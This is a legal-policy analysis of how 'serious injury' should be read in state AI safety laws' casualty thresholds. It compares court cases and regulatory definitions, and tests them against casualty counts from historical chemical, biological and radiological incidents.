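- In Potter v. Firestone (1993), four Californians had drunk well water contaminated with chemicals from a tire factory's waste. The California Supreme Court held that people without a present injury can normally recover for fear of cancer only if they will more likely than not develop it.
- In Caronia v. Philip Morris (2013), long-term smokers without lung cancer wanted the company to pay for scans. New York's Court of Appeals refused to create a separate right to medical monitoring for people with no physical injury.
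- In Berry v. City of Chicago (2020), residents said that work on water mains had put lead in their tap water. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a raised risk of harm is not itself an injury.

Courts don't fully agree. *Potter* allowed the cost of medical monitoring in some cases without a present injury, and in *Donovan v. Philip Morris* (2009), the highest court in Massachusetts let smokers seek monitoring if they could show small physical changes from smoking and a raised risk of cancer. A patient with measurable lung damage has a better claim to be injured than one with only a raised risk. Judges in these cases also worried that millions of healthy people would sue, but that concern has little force under laws that pay victims nothing.

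Even so, these decisions make it very unlikely that all 20,000 people in the city would count. But the developer can't put the total at zero, because a half-point increase in the risk of fatal cancer across 20,000 people means about 100 additional deaths, all from a single incident. The threshold has no time limit like the nuclear rule's 30 days, so a foreseeable risk of 100 cancer deaths should meet it even if the first death is ten years away.

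The delay makes the deaths harder to prove. Many people in the city would have developed cancer anyway, and doctors usually can't tell which cases the dust caused. Scientists also disagree about how much low doses raise the risk, so the estimate of 100 could be much too high or too low. A developer can still use such an estimate in a risk assessment, which doesn't require identifying the victims, but after a real attack it would have to decide within days whether to report deaths that nobody could yet observe.

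## Whether temporary and non-disabling injuries count

A broken arm usually heals within a few months. If injuries that heal count as serious, an attack could reach the casualty threshold even if most of its victims were soon back at work.

An injury can be temporary but disabling, such as one that keeps a person in bed for three weeks before they recover. Losing the tip of a little finger is permanent, but the person can still do nearly everything they did before. A strict reading of "serious injury" could exclude either injury.

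### Damage, treatment and duration

Legal definitions mainly measure the seriousness of an injury by the damage to the body, the treatment it needs, or how long its effects last.

The US Department of Transportation's national definition of serious injury in road crashes is based almost entirely on physical damage. It lists broken arms and legs, crush injuries, paralysis, cuts that expose muscle or cause significant blood loss, and second- or third-degree burns over at least 10 percent of the body. It also includes people who are still unconscious when they leave the scene. The formal term is "suspected serious injury", so the classification doesn't have to wait for a diagnosis. Under a damage test like this one, a broken arm counts immediately, whether or not it later heals.

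European railways classify injuries by the length of the hospital stay, whether or not the passenger recovers. ERA's *Serious injury (seriously injured person)*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, counts a passenger as seriously injured if an accident puts them in the hospital for more than 24 hours. If two passengers each break an arm and recover completely, the one who had surgery and stayed two nights counts, but the one who went home in a cast doesn't.

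New York's criminal law mostly uses a duration test, so an injury may not count as serious if the victim recovers. In *People v. Felipe* (Mercure, 2010), a man had repeatedly punched and bitten a woman while trying to rape her. She spent several days in the hospital, long enough to meet the railway test's 24-hour threshold, and missed a month of work. An appeal court held that prosecutors hadn't proved a serious physical injury, because they had no medical evidence that she needed the month off and no evidence that she still had symptoms after it.

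Many definitions mix these measures. The aviation rule in the eCFR combines a list of types of damage with a hospitalization test. California's definition of "serious bodily injury" is mostly a list of types of damage. The state's definition of "great bodily injury" specifies none of the three measures, and jurors can weigh all of them. Neither California term requires medical treatment. Liu cited a 2012 case for the point that an injury can qualify without needing any.

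### Six injuries under six definitions

Small differences in the facts can change the result, so the table assumes the following injuries:

- a simple broken arm that a doctor sets the same day, with six weeks in a cast and a full recovery
- a concussion with a minute of unconsciousness, no hospital admission, and headaches that stop within two weeks
- a long, deep cut on the forearm that takes 20 stitches in the emergency room and misses the nerves and tendons
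- a blistering burn the size of a coin that heals in two weeks
- smoke inhalation, with one night in the hospital for observation and no treatment
- the loss of the tip of a little finger, without a hospital admission

"Yes" and "no" mean the answer is fairly clear, though rarely certain. "Disputed" means a judge or jury could reasonably decide either way.

| Injury | California great bodily injury | California serious bodily injury | New York serious physical injury | New York no-fault serious injury | California workplace law | US aviation law |
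|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken arm | Disputed: up to the jury | Yes | Disputed: cases conflict | Yes | No | Yes |
| Concussion | Disputed: up to the jury | Yes | No | No | No | Disputed: the brain is an internal organ |
| Deep cut | Disputed: up to the jury | Yes | No | Disputed: depends on the scar | No | Disputed: depends on bleeding and muscle damage |
| Small burn | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
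| Smoke inhalation | No | No | No | No | No: observation doesn't count | Disputed: depends on harm to the lungs |
| Lost fingertip | Disputed, but likely | Disputed, but likely | Disputed: permanent but small | Disputed: may be "dismemberment" | Yes | Yes: it damages nerves |

The hardest injury to classify is a broken arm under New York's criminal law. The wired-shut jaw in *People v. Dillon* (Clark, 2024) didn't count as a serious injury, which suggests that a simple broken arm wouldn't either. But in *People v. Mohammed* (1990), the New York Appellate Division upheld the assault conviction of a man who broke a woman's upper arm with a karate chop. The court found a "protracted impairment of health" because her arm had to stay immobilized for several weeks.

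*The Criminal Law Definition of Serious Physical Injury Is Not the Standard* (New York Appellate Digest, 2018) describes a more recent ruling that went further, holding that more than two weeks of immobilization was enough for a small child's broken arm to qualify. The ruling came from a family court child abuse case, where the legal standard is looser, but the court used the same phrase about protracted impairment.

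Courts don't always treat broken jaws the same way. In *People v Wilkins*, on the New York Courts website, a surgeon had also wired the victim's jaw shut, but there the victim and a doctor testified to effects that lasted several months, and the conviction stood. The result seems to depend heavily on the victim's testimony about life after the injury.

The concussion is clearer because California's list includes both concussion and loss of consciousness, while New York's courts look for something worse. *People v. Hilton* (Aarons, 2018) upheld the conviction of a man who had punched a police officer unconscious, fracturing the officer's temple and making his brain swell. More than a year later, the officer still had dizziness, memory loss and headaches that sometimes kept him in bed all day. In *People v. Reilly*, the victim had a concussion and a bruised brain, and the hospital considered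 the condition life-threatening. A person whose headaches stop within two weeks has neither lasting symptoms nor a life-threatening condition.

In New York, whether a cut is a serious physical injury usually depends on what tissue the blade reached. The victim in *People v. Stewart* (2011) had four wounds from a sharp instrument, but only one needed stitches, a cut of six to seven centimeters on his inner forearm. He spent one day in the hospital. The state's highest court held that this wasn't a serious physical injury, partly because nothing showed that the scars were objectively "distressing or objectionable". In *People v. Willock*, by contrast, a single cut to an index finger was enough because it severed tendons and nerves and left the finger permanently stiff and numb.

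A night of observation in hospital also does little to show that an injury is serious. In *People v. Sleasman* (Rose, 2005), a woman with a knife wound in her neck needed two units of blood and stayed overnight. Tests showed that the knife had missed her windpipe and the major blood vessels, and the court found no substantial risk of death. Someone who breathed smoke, needed no treatment and went home the next morning has a much weaker case for serious injury.

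The closest New York case to the loss of a fingertip may be *People v Everett*, in which the permanent loss of four front teeth counted as a serious physical injury. Losing a fingertip is also permanent, but it may affect daily life less.

None of the six injuries clearly qualifies under every definition. The fingertip injury comes closest, since no definition clearly excludes it, and the broken arm is next. The burn and the smoke inhalation qualify under almost no definition outside aviation. Whether the concussion and the cut qualify depends most on which law applies. Each clearly qualifies under only one definition, the same California one.

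California's workplace law and New York's criminal law exclude most of the same injuries, but for different reasons. If the broken arm required surgery and a two-night hospital stay, it would count under California's law, but whether it counted under New York's would still depend on the recovery. If the concussion caused a year of migraines but no hospital stay, it would probably count under New York's law but still not under California's.

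These differences can change a casualty total substantially. Suppose a bomb kills 10 people and leaves 15 with broken arms, 15 with concussions and 15 with deep cuts, all like those in the table. The total is 55 under California's definition of serious bodily injury and 10 under its workplace law. Under New York's criminal law it is 10 or 25, depending on whether the broken arms count. Under the state's no-fault law it is between 25 and 40, depending on how many of the scars count.

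### Whether a serious injury has to last

The AI laws don't mention permanence or disability, and both *Escobar* and the wording of California's workplace law count against inferring a requirement of either. New York's no-fault definition, in New York State Senate's *S. 9008--C* (2026), also counts against it, because it uses "permanent" in only two of its categories.

The same New York bill doesn't require a serious injury to be permanent. It kept "a fracture" without any requirement that it heal badly, and it kept "significant limitation" of a body function without the word "permanent". A developer could argue that the state no longer considers temporary injuries serious, because the bill deleted the no-fault category for injuries "of a non-permanent nature". But that deletion removed only one way of proving that a temporary injury is serious.

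New York's strict criminal cases also support a permanence rule less than they seem to, because the judges were applying the word "protracted," which the AI laws' casualty threshold lacks. In *Dillon*, Clark wrote that the court didn't "minimize the trauma and pain" of the victim but was "constrained" to reduce the conviction. Without "protracted" in the statute, the court might well have reached a different result. Most people would surely say that the woman in *Felipe*, who spent several days in the hospital, had been seriously injured.

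The case for requiring disability is even weaker. Several definitions count injuries that barely limit what a person can do, such as the loss of a fingertip under workplace law, a scar under the no-fault law and injury to four front teeth under New York's criminal law. The court in *Stewart* also left open the possibility that severe enough pain could by itself count as a protracted impairment of health.

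The best argument for a high bar is still that the statutes pair "serious injury" with "death" and use the word "catastrophic". Few people would call an accident a catastrophe if it put 51 people in casts and killed nobody. Courts normally follow a statute's own definition of a term even when it is broader than the ordinary meaning, but not always. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman spread chemicals on a rival's door and mailbox, and the rival got a minor burn on her thumb. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to apply a law against chemical weapons, partly because nobody would ordinarily call this a chemical weapon. A developer could similarly argue that nobody would ordinarily call 51 broken arms "catastrophic".

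*Bond*, though, involved a serious federal charge over one injured thumb. Fifty-one fractures in one incident would be a major accident, and the consequence under the AI laws is mostly paperwork. The threshold already excludes small events by requiring more than 50 casualties, so each injury doesn't have to be catastrophic. Nor does an injury have to be nearly fatal just because it is listed next to "death". Liu cited an earlier California ruling that great and serious bodily injury both include harm that doesn't threaten the victim's life.

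A court is unlikely to require that an injury be permanent or disabling. The high bar is still a good reason to exclude injuries that are only painful or inconvenient, and it makes middle cases, such as a concussion, harder to include.

### Which healing injuries to include

The count should include anyone who nearly died, however fast they recovered. Even New York's criminal law, the strictest of the six about healing, counts injuries that create a substantial risk of death. The count should also include people who needed surgery or other inpatient treatment for their injuries, even if they recovered fully. Including them is a little less certain because of cases like *Felipe*, but it fits the ordinary meaning of "serious injury" and most safety laws.

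Broken arms and legs that doctors treat without admitting the patient are more likely than not to count as serious injuries. Three of the six definitions in the table clearly include a broken arm, and so does the national definition for road crashes. The main evidence against counting these fractures is California's workplace law, which is otherwise a good guide, so a developer that left them out would have a respectable argument. The case for counting broken fingers, toes and noses is much weaker, since even the broad aviation rule excludes simple fractures of all three.

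Losing a fingertip probably counts too, though this is less certain than the table might suggest. Workplace and aviation rules include it partly because an amputation is easy to identify, and a court thinking about catastrophes might find it too minor. Losing a whole finger or a hand is much more likely to count.

A concussion with a minute of unconsciousness is about as likely to count as a serious injury as not, and it would probably count if symptoms lasted for months. Deep cuts should not count unless they damage nerves, muscles or tendons, cause dangerous bleeding or seriously disfigure someone. Small burns and overnight hospital stays for observation very likely do not count either.

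A developer assessing a risk in advance can't assume that every injury will be mild. *Although the Evidence of Serious Physical Injury Was Insufficient* (Freeman, 2021) describes a case in which attackers stabbed a victim several times without injuring any internal organs. The court reduced the convictions to attempts because there was no evidence of lasting harm. But someone predicting 60 such stabbings would have to expect some to injure an organ. Similarly, a developer that predicts 200 concussions might leave out most of them, but if one in ten would need inpatient treatment or cause months of symptoms, it should still add 20 people to the total.

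## Past attacks and accidents counted under each definition

In the fall of 1984, members of a religious commune deliberately poisoned people with salmonella in The Dalles, Oregon. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, a medical review, reports that 751 people fell ill. Nobody died, and the usual figure for hospital admissions is 45. The total would be about 15 times the casualty threshold if every illness counted as a serious injury, but six people short of it if only hospital patients counted.

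AI played no part in the Oregon outbreak or in the later sarin attacks in Japan, the radiation accident in Brazil or the anthrax letters in the United States, so none of them could meet the full definition of a catastrophic risk. But they harmed people through germs, poison and radiation, as the weapons named in the AI statutes would, so their casualties are a realistic test of the "more than 50" threshold.

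Four ways of counting cover most of the range between a strict and a loose reading of "serious injury":

- the lasting-harm count: deaths plus people with a lasting impairment, roughly as in New York's criminal law
- the hospital count: deaths plus people whom a hospital admitted, roughly as in workplace safety law
- the diagnosis count: deaths plus everyone with a diagnosed illness or injury
- the psychological count: everyone in the diagnosis count, plus people whose only diagnosis is a psychological illness

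Each person counts once.

### Salmonella in Oregon

In The Dalles, 751 people were diagnosed and 45 were hospitalized. The number with lasting harm is harder to estimate. It would reach 51 only if about one patient in 15 had a lasting impairment. Salmonella can cause joint pain that lasts for months, but a rate that high seems unlikely.

The review describes all 751 patients as having "severe gastrointestinal poisoning", although hospitals admitted only about 6 percent of them. A reader who treated "severe" as a legal category would count 751 serious injuries. Some cases were grave. One woman gave birth while ill, her baby was in septic shock, and both barely survived.

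The main scientific study, *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* (1997), compared groups of restaurant customers and employees to find out what had made people ill, not how ill they were. Researchers investigating an outbreak have little reason to grade each patient's injury.

How the Oregon outbreak counts also depends on what a single incident is. The cases came in two waves, with at least 88 people in the first and at least 586 in the second. On the diagnosis count, each wave exceeds 50, so a developer would gain nothing by arguing that the waves were separate incidents. A better argument would be that each restaurant was a separate incident. Investigators traced most of the infections to 10 restaurants, an average of no more than about 75 patients each, so some of the 10 may have had fewer than 51.

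### Sarin in Tokyo and Matsumoto

On March 20, 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. *Deliberate chemical attack* (Byers, 2014) reports 12 deaths, 54 people severely injured, 980 moderately affected and more than 5,000 who sought medical help. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* (Sugiyama, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2020) cites police figures of 13 deaths and 6,226 injury reports. A more recent news article, *Ex-ER Doctor Recalls Fear Treating Victims in 1995 Sarin Attack*, reports 14 deaths.

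The diagnosis count is at least 1,046 if it includes only the dead, severe and moderate cases in Byers. It could be as high as 6,226, but that figure includes injuries reported to the police, and such a report isn't a diagnosis. Both figures far exceed 50.

The best hospital records come from St. Luke's International Hospital, near one of the affected stations. *Sarin poisoning on Tokyo subway* (Ohbu, Yamashina and colleagues, 1997) describes 641 victims who came to the hospital on the day of the attack. Five arrived with their breathing or heart stopped; two of them died and three recovered completely. The hospital kept another 106 people with mild to moderate symptoms and sent the rest home after six hours of observation. Adding the 11 people who died elsewhere to those 111 patients gives 122.

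The total for the whole city was much higher. The Moscow Times' *Suspect Also Injured In Nerve Gas Assault* reports that police said the day after the attack that nearly 700 people were still in the hospital and another 75 were in critical condition. With the deaths, these figures suggest a hospital count of about 800.

*The Sarin Disaster in Tokyo*, a preliminary report by disaster observers, found that most patients admitted to St. Luke's left within two days. The Los Angeles Times article *Luck Played Role in Aid for Victims* reported that only two were still there nine days after the attack. The aviation rule requires a hospital stay of more than 48 hours, so it would exclude most of these patients unless they had another qualifying injury. The attack would probably still meet the casualty threshold, because the dead and the severely injured alone total 66.

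If only lasting harm counts as serious injury, the total depends on what evidence a court would accept. With 13 deaths, it would reach 51 if 38 survivors, about 0.6 percent of the roughly 6,200, had a lasting impairment. Counting only the clearest cases, the few patients who suffered brain damage from lack of oxygen, might bring the total to under 20.

Survivors report far more. Sugiyama and colleagues found that about 40 percent of those who answered a questionnaire 12 years after the attack (roughly 108 of 271) reported numbness in a limb, compared with 2.3 percent of Japanese men in their forties in a national survey. Between 60 and 70 percent reported blurred vision. No doctor confirmed these symptoms for the study, and some will have had other causes. But if half of the 108 had lasting nerve damage from the sarin, the Tokyo attack would meet the threshold.

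Aum Shinrikyo attacked the city of Matsumoto with sarin in June 1994. *What lessons can we learn from the Japanese sarin attacks?* (2005) reports that hospitals admitted 58 people and that seven others died without reaching one, for a total of 65. It also reports that all 58 recovered, but the Los Angeles Times mentioned a woman who was still on life support nine months later. Sugiyama and colleagues give eight deaths, and she may be the eighth.

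The lasting-harm count for Matsumoto is therefore at least eight but probably well under 50. *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack*, a review of published studies, reports that doctors treated 272 survivors that day, so the diagnosis count is at least 279. That count could reach 668 if it includes everyone Sugiyama and colleagues describe as injured.

### Radiation in Goiânia

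In September 1987, two people looking for scrap removed part of a cancer-treatment machine from an abandoned clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, and broke it open. The part contained a radioactive cesium-137 salt that glowed blue in the dark. Friends and relatives came to look at it, and some took pieces home. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) calls this one of the most serious radiological accidents up to that time.

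Hospitals treated 20 people, four of whom died. Another 30, mostly neighbors and relatives of the victims, stayed in a separate care unit, mainly so that staff could remove radioactive material from them. Including them would bring the total to 50, one short of the threshold.

Oliveira, Hunt and colleagues (1991), in *Medical and Related Aspects of the Goiania Accident*, counted 28 people with local radiation injuries such as burned skin, at least 14 with weakened bone marrow, and eight with acute radiation syndrome, the illness that follows a large dose to the whole body. Many patients must have had more than one of these conditions, because 19 of the 20 in the hospital had skin injuries. The three figures add up to 50 if nobody is counted twice, so between 28 and 50 people had at least one of these conditions, unless doctors missed some cases.

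Lasting harm includes at least the four deaths and one amputation. Five more patients had surgery, and ten had deep wounds that appeared weeks after the first burns. *Systemic Arterial Hypertension in Patients Exposed to Cesium-137 in Goiânia-GO* describes a high-priority group of 40 patients who had radiation skin damage or received higher doses. If all 40 had a lasting impairment, the total including the four deaths would be 44.

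The Goiânia accident clearly meets the casualty threshold only if contamination counts as an injury. Officials checked about 112,000 people and found radioactive contamination on 249, of whom 120 had it only on their clothes or shoes and 129 had it on or in their bodies. A test based on treatment would give a lower number. Doctors gave 46 people Prussian Blue, a drug that helps the body get rid of cesium. Even if none of the four people who died were among those 46, the total would be only 50.

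### The anthrax letters

In the fall of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news companies and two senators. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002) reports 22 cases. Eleven people had inhalational anthrax, which infects people through the lungs, and five of them died. The other 11 had the milder skin form, though four of those cases were only suspected.

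Twenty-two people were diagnosed with anthrax. A laboratory worker who later caught it while processing samples for the investigation would be the 23rd if that illness arose from the same incident.

The 11 people with inhalational anthrax almost certainly all needed hospital care. In New Jersey, four people had skin infections and two had inhalational anthrax. *Epidemiologic Investigations of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, New Jersey, 2001* (Greene, Reefhuis and colleagues, 2002) found that five of these six went into the hospital. At least three of those five must have had the skin form, which puts the national total of people hospitalized between 14 and 21.

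UPI's *Anthrax Symptoms Persist One Year Later* (2004) reports that eight of the 15 survivors whom government researchers examined had not returned to work a year after the attack. If being out of work counts as lasting impairment, the lasting-harm count is at least 13, though some of the eight may have stayed away because of psychological distress. In any case, the count can't exceed the 22 diagnosed cases.

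About 32,000 people started taking antibiotics as a precaution. Nasal swabs found spores in 28 of 625 people who might have been exposed in a Senate office building. Exposure alone very likely isn't an injury, but counting those 28 people as injured would bring the total to 50, or 51 with the laboratory worker.

### Trauma among survivors

Sugiyama and colleagues also looked for signs of trauma among survivors of the Tokyo attack. A nonprofit, the Recovery Support Center, had offered survivors yearly health checks since 2000, and the researchers analyzed ten years of its questionnaires. One questionnaire, the Impact of Event Scale–Revised, has 22 questions about flashbacks, avoidance and constant alertness. The researchers treated a score of 25 or more out of 88 as a sign of post-traumatic stress.

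Over the ten years, 35.1 percent of respondents reached that score (43.3 percent of the women and 28.4 percent of the men). Older respondents were also at higher risk. The researchers found no significant decline over time after adjusting for age and sex, although they reported a rate of 25.8 percent in the final year.

These figures can't be applied to all survivors. The study covered 747 of them, or 12 percent, and more than a quarter of the participants took part only once. The victims had little in common except the trains they were on, so the center had no full list of whom to invite, and people who still felt ill had more reason to go. In the final year, frequent and infrequent participants had similar rates of post-traumatic stress, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't show how survivors who never came were doing. The published margin of error, 33.9 to 36.2 percent, also looks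 too narrow for a sample of 747.

Other limits matter more for a legal count. The psychological count requires a diagnosis, and a questionnaire score isn't one. The data start five years after the attack, so they leave out anyone who had PTSD for a year or two and then recovered. The researchers also had no measure of how much sarin each person had inhaled. Physical and psychological symptoms tended to occur together, and the researchers thought distress might be causing some of the physical ones. A developer would therefore struggle to tell whether a tired, dizzy survivor had nerve damage, a psychological illness or both.

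Little other research exists to check these results against. *Chronic neurobehavioral effects of Tokyo subway sarin poisoning* compared 18 patients with 18 other people six to eight months after the attack. That sample is far too small to estimate how common trauma was. *Short and long-term health consequences of the 2013 Sarin attack in Ghouta*, about a much deadlier attack in Syria, says its authors knew of no earlier study that systematically documented the long-term effects of chemical weapons in the Syrian war.

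Studies of bombings and other attacks have found lower but still substantial rates of PTSD. *Problems and Needs Persist for Oklahoma City Bombing Survivors Many Years Later* reports that 28 percent of directly exposed Kenyan civilians had PTSD three years after the 1998 bombing of the US embassy in Nairobi. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder among Survivors of the September 11, 2001 Attacks*, a literature review, cites a study of 45 people who had been in or near the World Trade Center. Seven months after the attacks, 16 percent of the men and 13 percent of the women had PTSD, a total of only six or seven people.

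If those rates of 13 and 28 percent held elsewhere, an attack that directly exposed 400 people would leave 52 or 112 of them with trauma, which could be enough to reach the threshold without any other injuries.

Counting psychological illness adds little to the Tokyo total, because most of the people in the survey were presumably already in the diagnosis count for their physical symptoms. It matters more in events with few physical injuries and many frightened people. Goiânia would reach 51 with between one and 23 more people diagnosed with a psychological illness. The authorities there evacuated about 200 people from their homes, and if 13 percent of them developed PTSD, that would be 26. The anthrax letters would reach 51 with 29 more people diagnosed, fewer than one in a thousand of those who started antibiotics. Nobody seems to have counted such diagnoses in either case, but both events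 could well reach 51.

### The five events compared

An asterisk marks a total for which the data allow only a range or a rough estimate. "Yes" means more than 50.

| Event | Lasting-harm count | Hospital count | Diagnosis count | Psychological count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon salmonella, 1984 | Probably under 50*: no | 45: no | 751: yes | 751 or more*: yes |
| Goiânia radiation, 1987 | 5 to 44*: no | 20: no | 28 to 50*: no | 28 or more*: unclear |
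| Matsumoto sarin, 1994 | 8 or more*: probably no | 65: yes | 279 to 668*: yes | 279 or more*: yes |
| Tokyo sarin, 1995 | Under 20 to several hundred*: probably yes | 122 to about 800*: yes | 1,046 to 6,226*: yes | 1,046 or more*: yes |
| US anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 to 22*: no | 14 to 21*: no | 22: no | 22 or more*: unclear |

Whether the Oregon and Matsumoto attacks meet the casualty threshold depends on the definition of serious injury. Oregon meets it only if illnesses that people recovered from at home count, while Matsumoto meets it if a hospital stay is enough. Tokyo meets it under almost any definition, and could fail only if a court counted only lasting harm and rejected the survivors' own accounts of it. Goiânia and the anthrax letters fall short under every physical definition.

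In these five events, the meaning of "serious injury" makes more difference than lawmakers' halving of the threshold, though five events are too few to prove much. Going back to California's earlier threshold of more than 100 people would clearly reverse only one answer in the table, the one based on Matsumoto's hospital count of 65.

The anthrax letters fall short of SB 53's casualty threshold, even though the law's findings mention "biological attacks" as a possible cause of catastrophe. The threshold applies to a foreseeable risk, while the number of people actually hurt depends partly on luck and medical care. Jernigan and colleagues concluded that antibiotics almost certainly prevented illness among Senate staff and probably did so among postal workers. A developer whose model could help someone repeat the attack would have to consider how many people might fall ill if nobody recognized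 the danger in time. That number could easily exceed 50, although the actual total was 22.

### Why the counts are unreliable

Small changes in hospital practice could reverse some of these results. Oregon's hospital count would have passed the threshold if doctors had admitted six of the 706 people they sent home or never saw, fewer than 1 percent. Matsumoto's would have fallen short if 15 of the 58 patients had stayed only for observation, which workplace safety law doesn't count as hospitalization.

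The number of hospital admissions falls when hospitals are crowded and rises when they admit people as a precaution. Both probably happened in Tokyo, where St. Luke's received more than 600 people in a day, and the published figures don't show which had the larger effect. In Ghouta, volunteers took victims to overwhelmed field hospitals, where formal admission may have indicated very little about how badly someone was hurt.

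Ambulance records would be even less reliable. *The Sarin Disaster in Tokyo* reports that only 64 of the 730 people St. Luke's evaluated came by ambulance. Most of the others walked or came by car.

People who fear they were exposed can greatly inflate an early count. In Goiânia, officials checked about 450 people for each one they found contaminated. Oliveira and colleagues attribute this to alarming public information about the water supply and the risk to pregnant women. *Surveillance for Anthrax Cases Associated with Contaminated Letters* (Tan, Sandhu and colleagues, 2002) reports 464 possible cases of inhalational anthrax in and around New Jersey after the anthrax letters. When officials changed the criteria for reporting a possible case, the daily average fell from 18 to three.

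Some of the people who come forward are ill from something else. Baggett, Rhodes and colleagues (2005), in *No evidence of a mild form of inhalational Bacillus anthracis infection*, identified 144 additional people in the Washington area who were ill and might have been exposed to the spores, but found no evidence that they had a mild form of the disease. Counting everyone who was ill and might have been exposed would have raised the national total from 22 to 166.

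Tokyo's categories also vary by source. Byers counted 54 severely injured people and *Sarin Attack in the Tokyo Subway System* lists 53, but police had reported 75 in critical condition the day after the attack. Published totals for St. Luke's include 641, 730 and 750. According to *Gaps in Prehospital Care*, the 750 includes 110 medical staff who were themselves affected. Those 110 people are more than twice the casualty threshold, but only some articles include them in the total. *Lessons Learned from the Tokyo Subway Sarin Attack* attributes part of the confusion to the fire department, police, city government and hospitals acting independently.

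Doctors can also miss the cause. In Goiânia, the first 11 hospital patients had diagnoses such as food poisoning and skin disease, and more than two weeks passed before anyone confirmed that the cause was radiation. Jernigan and colleagues required laboratory evidence or a link to a contaminated place to count a case of anthrax, so they may have missed people whose doctors diagnosed an infected spider bite and treated it without testing. The official number of casualties was zero until a laboratory identified anthrax on October 3, 2001, although all nine people in the first group of cases had already fallen ill.

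## Who settles the meaning, and how it could be defined

The companies that train frontier models first decide what counts as a serious injury. They write the safety frameworks, run the risk assessments and judge whether an accident needs reporting, usually before any official or judge sees the numbers. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that this is deliberate. SB 53 trusts developers, who have much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims.

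A company's casualty estimate is hard to check without an agreed definition of "serious injury". If a company predicts 40 casualties from an attack, an official can't tell whether the figure is too low without knowing which injuries the company left out.

### The developers' own wording

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* uses "grave injury" instead of "serious injury". A footnote defines "severe harm" as the "death or grave injury" of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, but doesn't define "grave". Dictionaries define "serious" as grave, so the two adjectives may mean much the same thing. "Thousands" presumably means at least 2,000 people, about 40 times the 51 casualties in California's SB 53. An attack that killed 300 people and gravely injured 500 would meet California's casualty threshold but not OpenAI's. The company says that it set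 a high bar so that the worst risks get the most attention, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

OpenAI wrote that footnote before SB 53 became law. In May 2026, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European code for general-purpose models. The document defines "systemic risk" to include "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" that arise when the company builds, stores, uses or releases its most advanced models. "Foreseeable and material" matches SB 53, but "severe harm" doesn't. OpenAI (2026) also calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" for defining its approach to the most serious risks. Anyone who applied the footnote to the newer document would be using the wrong threshold for California.

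Anthropic describes its SB 53 framework in terms of dangers rather than casualties. The framework covers cyberattacks, the four kinds of weapon in the statute, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It uses tiers to evaluate what a model can do in each area. SB 53 allows this because its rules on frameworks also focus on capabilities.

The definition of serious injury hardly matters when a company tests whether a model could help someone release smallpox, because the casualties could pass 51 under any definition. It matters more for weaker weapons, like the salmonella that put 45 people in the hospital in Oregon and killed nobody. A company could argue for leaving such germs out of its tests if it counted only hospital patients, but not if it counted every illness.

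The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety argument chose yet another set of figures for severe harm, which match neither OpenAI's nor any state's.

A developer also has a reason not to define the phrase. All three states can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a published definition binds the company that wrote it. A company that promised to count every fracture and then left some out could be fined even if the statute didn't require it to count them. But leaving the phrase undefined is also risky, because California and Illinois require each framework to describe how the developer defines its thresholds. An attorney general could argue that a casualty threshold isn't defined if nobody knows which injuries count.

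### What state officials can do

No agency in the three states appears to have published a rule, form or guidance that defines "serious injury". New York's agency has the clearest power to write a definition. Section 1429, in the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), lets the office that implements the RAISE Act adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". A definition of an undefined term fits that description well. New York courts give less weight to an agency's view when the question is purely what a statute's words mean, so a developer could challenge the definition as too broad or too narrow, but the parties would then have a specific text to argue about.

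The office is very new. Spangler (2026) reported its first full-time hire in September, in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The office is called DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). It opened a registration portal on November 10, and large developers must register by January 1, 2027.

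Registration could be an easier first step than a rule. Each large developer has to file a disclosure statement, and under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the office decides what the statement must contain. The office could perhaps ask every company which injuries it counts as serious. The answers would show whether the companies disagree enough to justify a rule.

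California's officials have less power over the casualty clause. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". According to the California Legislature's September 2025 bill analysis, this review replaced an earlier plan to let the attorney general adjust, by regulation, which developers the bill covered. Neither plan included the definition of "catastrophic risk". A legislator could ask the attorney general for a formal opinion on what that phrase means, but a court wouldn't have to follow it.

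The state's reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, doesn't clarify the meaning of "serious injury" either. The page, from the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), links to the portal where developers and the public report incidents and refers readers to the text of the bill for more information.

Illinois's act has no counterpart to New York's section 1429. The Illinois General Assembly text does require the state's emergency management agency to publish a yearly report from 2029, including any changes to the law it recommends. New York's office has the same duty from 2028, under the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). Either agency could propose a definition, but its state legislature would have to pass it.

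Adding a definition of "serious injury" would be simple. New York's list of definitions still ended at number 16 in November 2026, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* (2026). A bill on the New York State Senate website would add "third party verifier" as number 17, and "serious injury" could be added as number 18.

Incident reports probably won't settle the question in public. All three states ask for the reasons an incident qualifies, so some companies will have to explain how they counted injuries. But the reports are exempt from public records laws, and the agencies publish only anonymized, aggregated information. Two developers could differ for years on whether to count simple fractures without either knowing it.

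Audits might show how companies interpret "serious injury." Large developers in Illinois must publish redacted reports from their yearly outside audits, which start in 2028. An auditor who asked how a company reached its casualty estimates could be the first outsider to record its interpretation. California may get audits too. Governor Newsom ordered officials in September 2026 to speed up a system for independently auditing AI models, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

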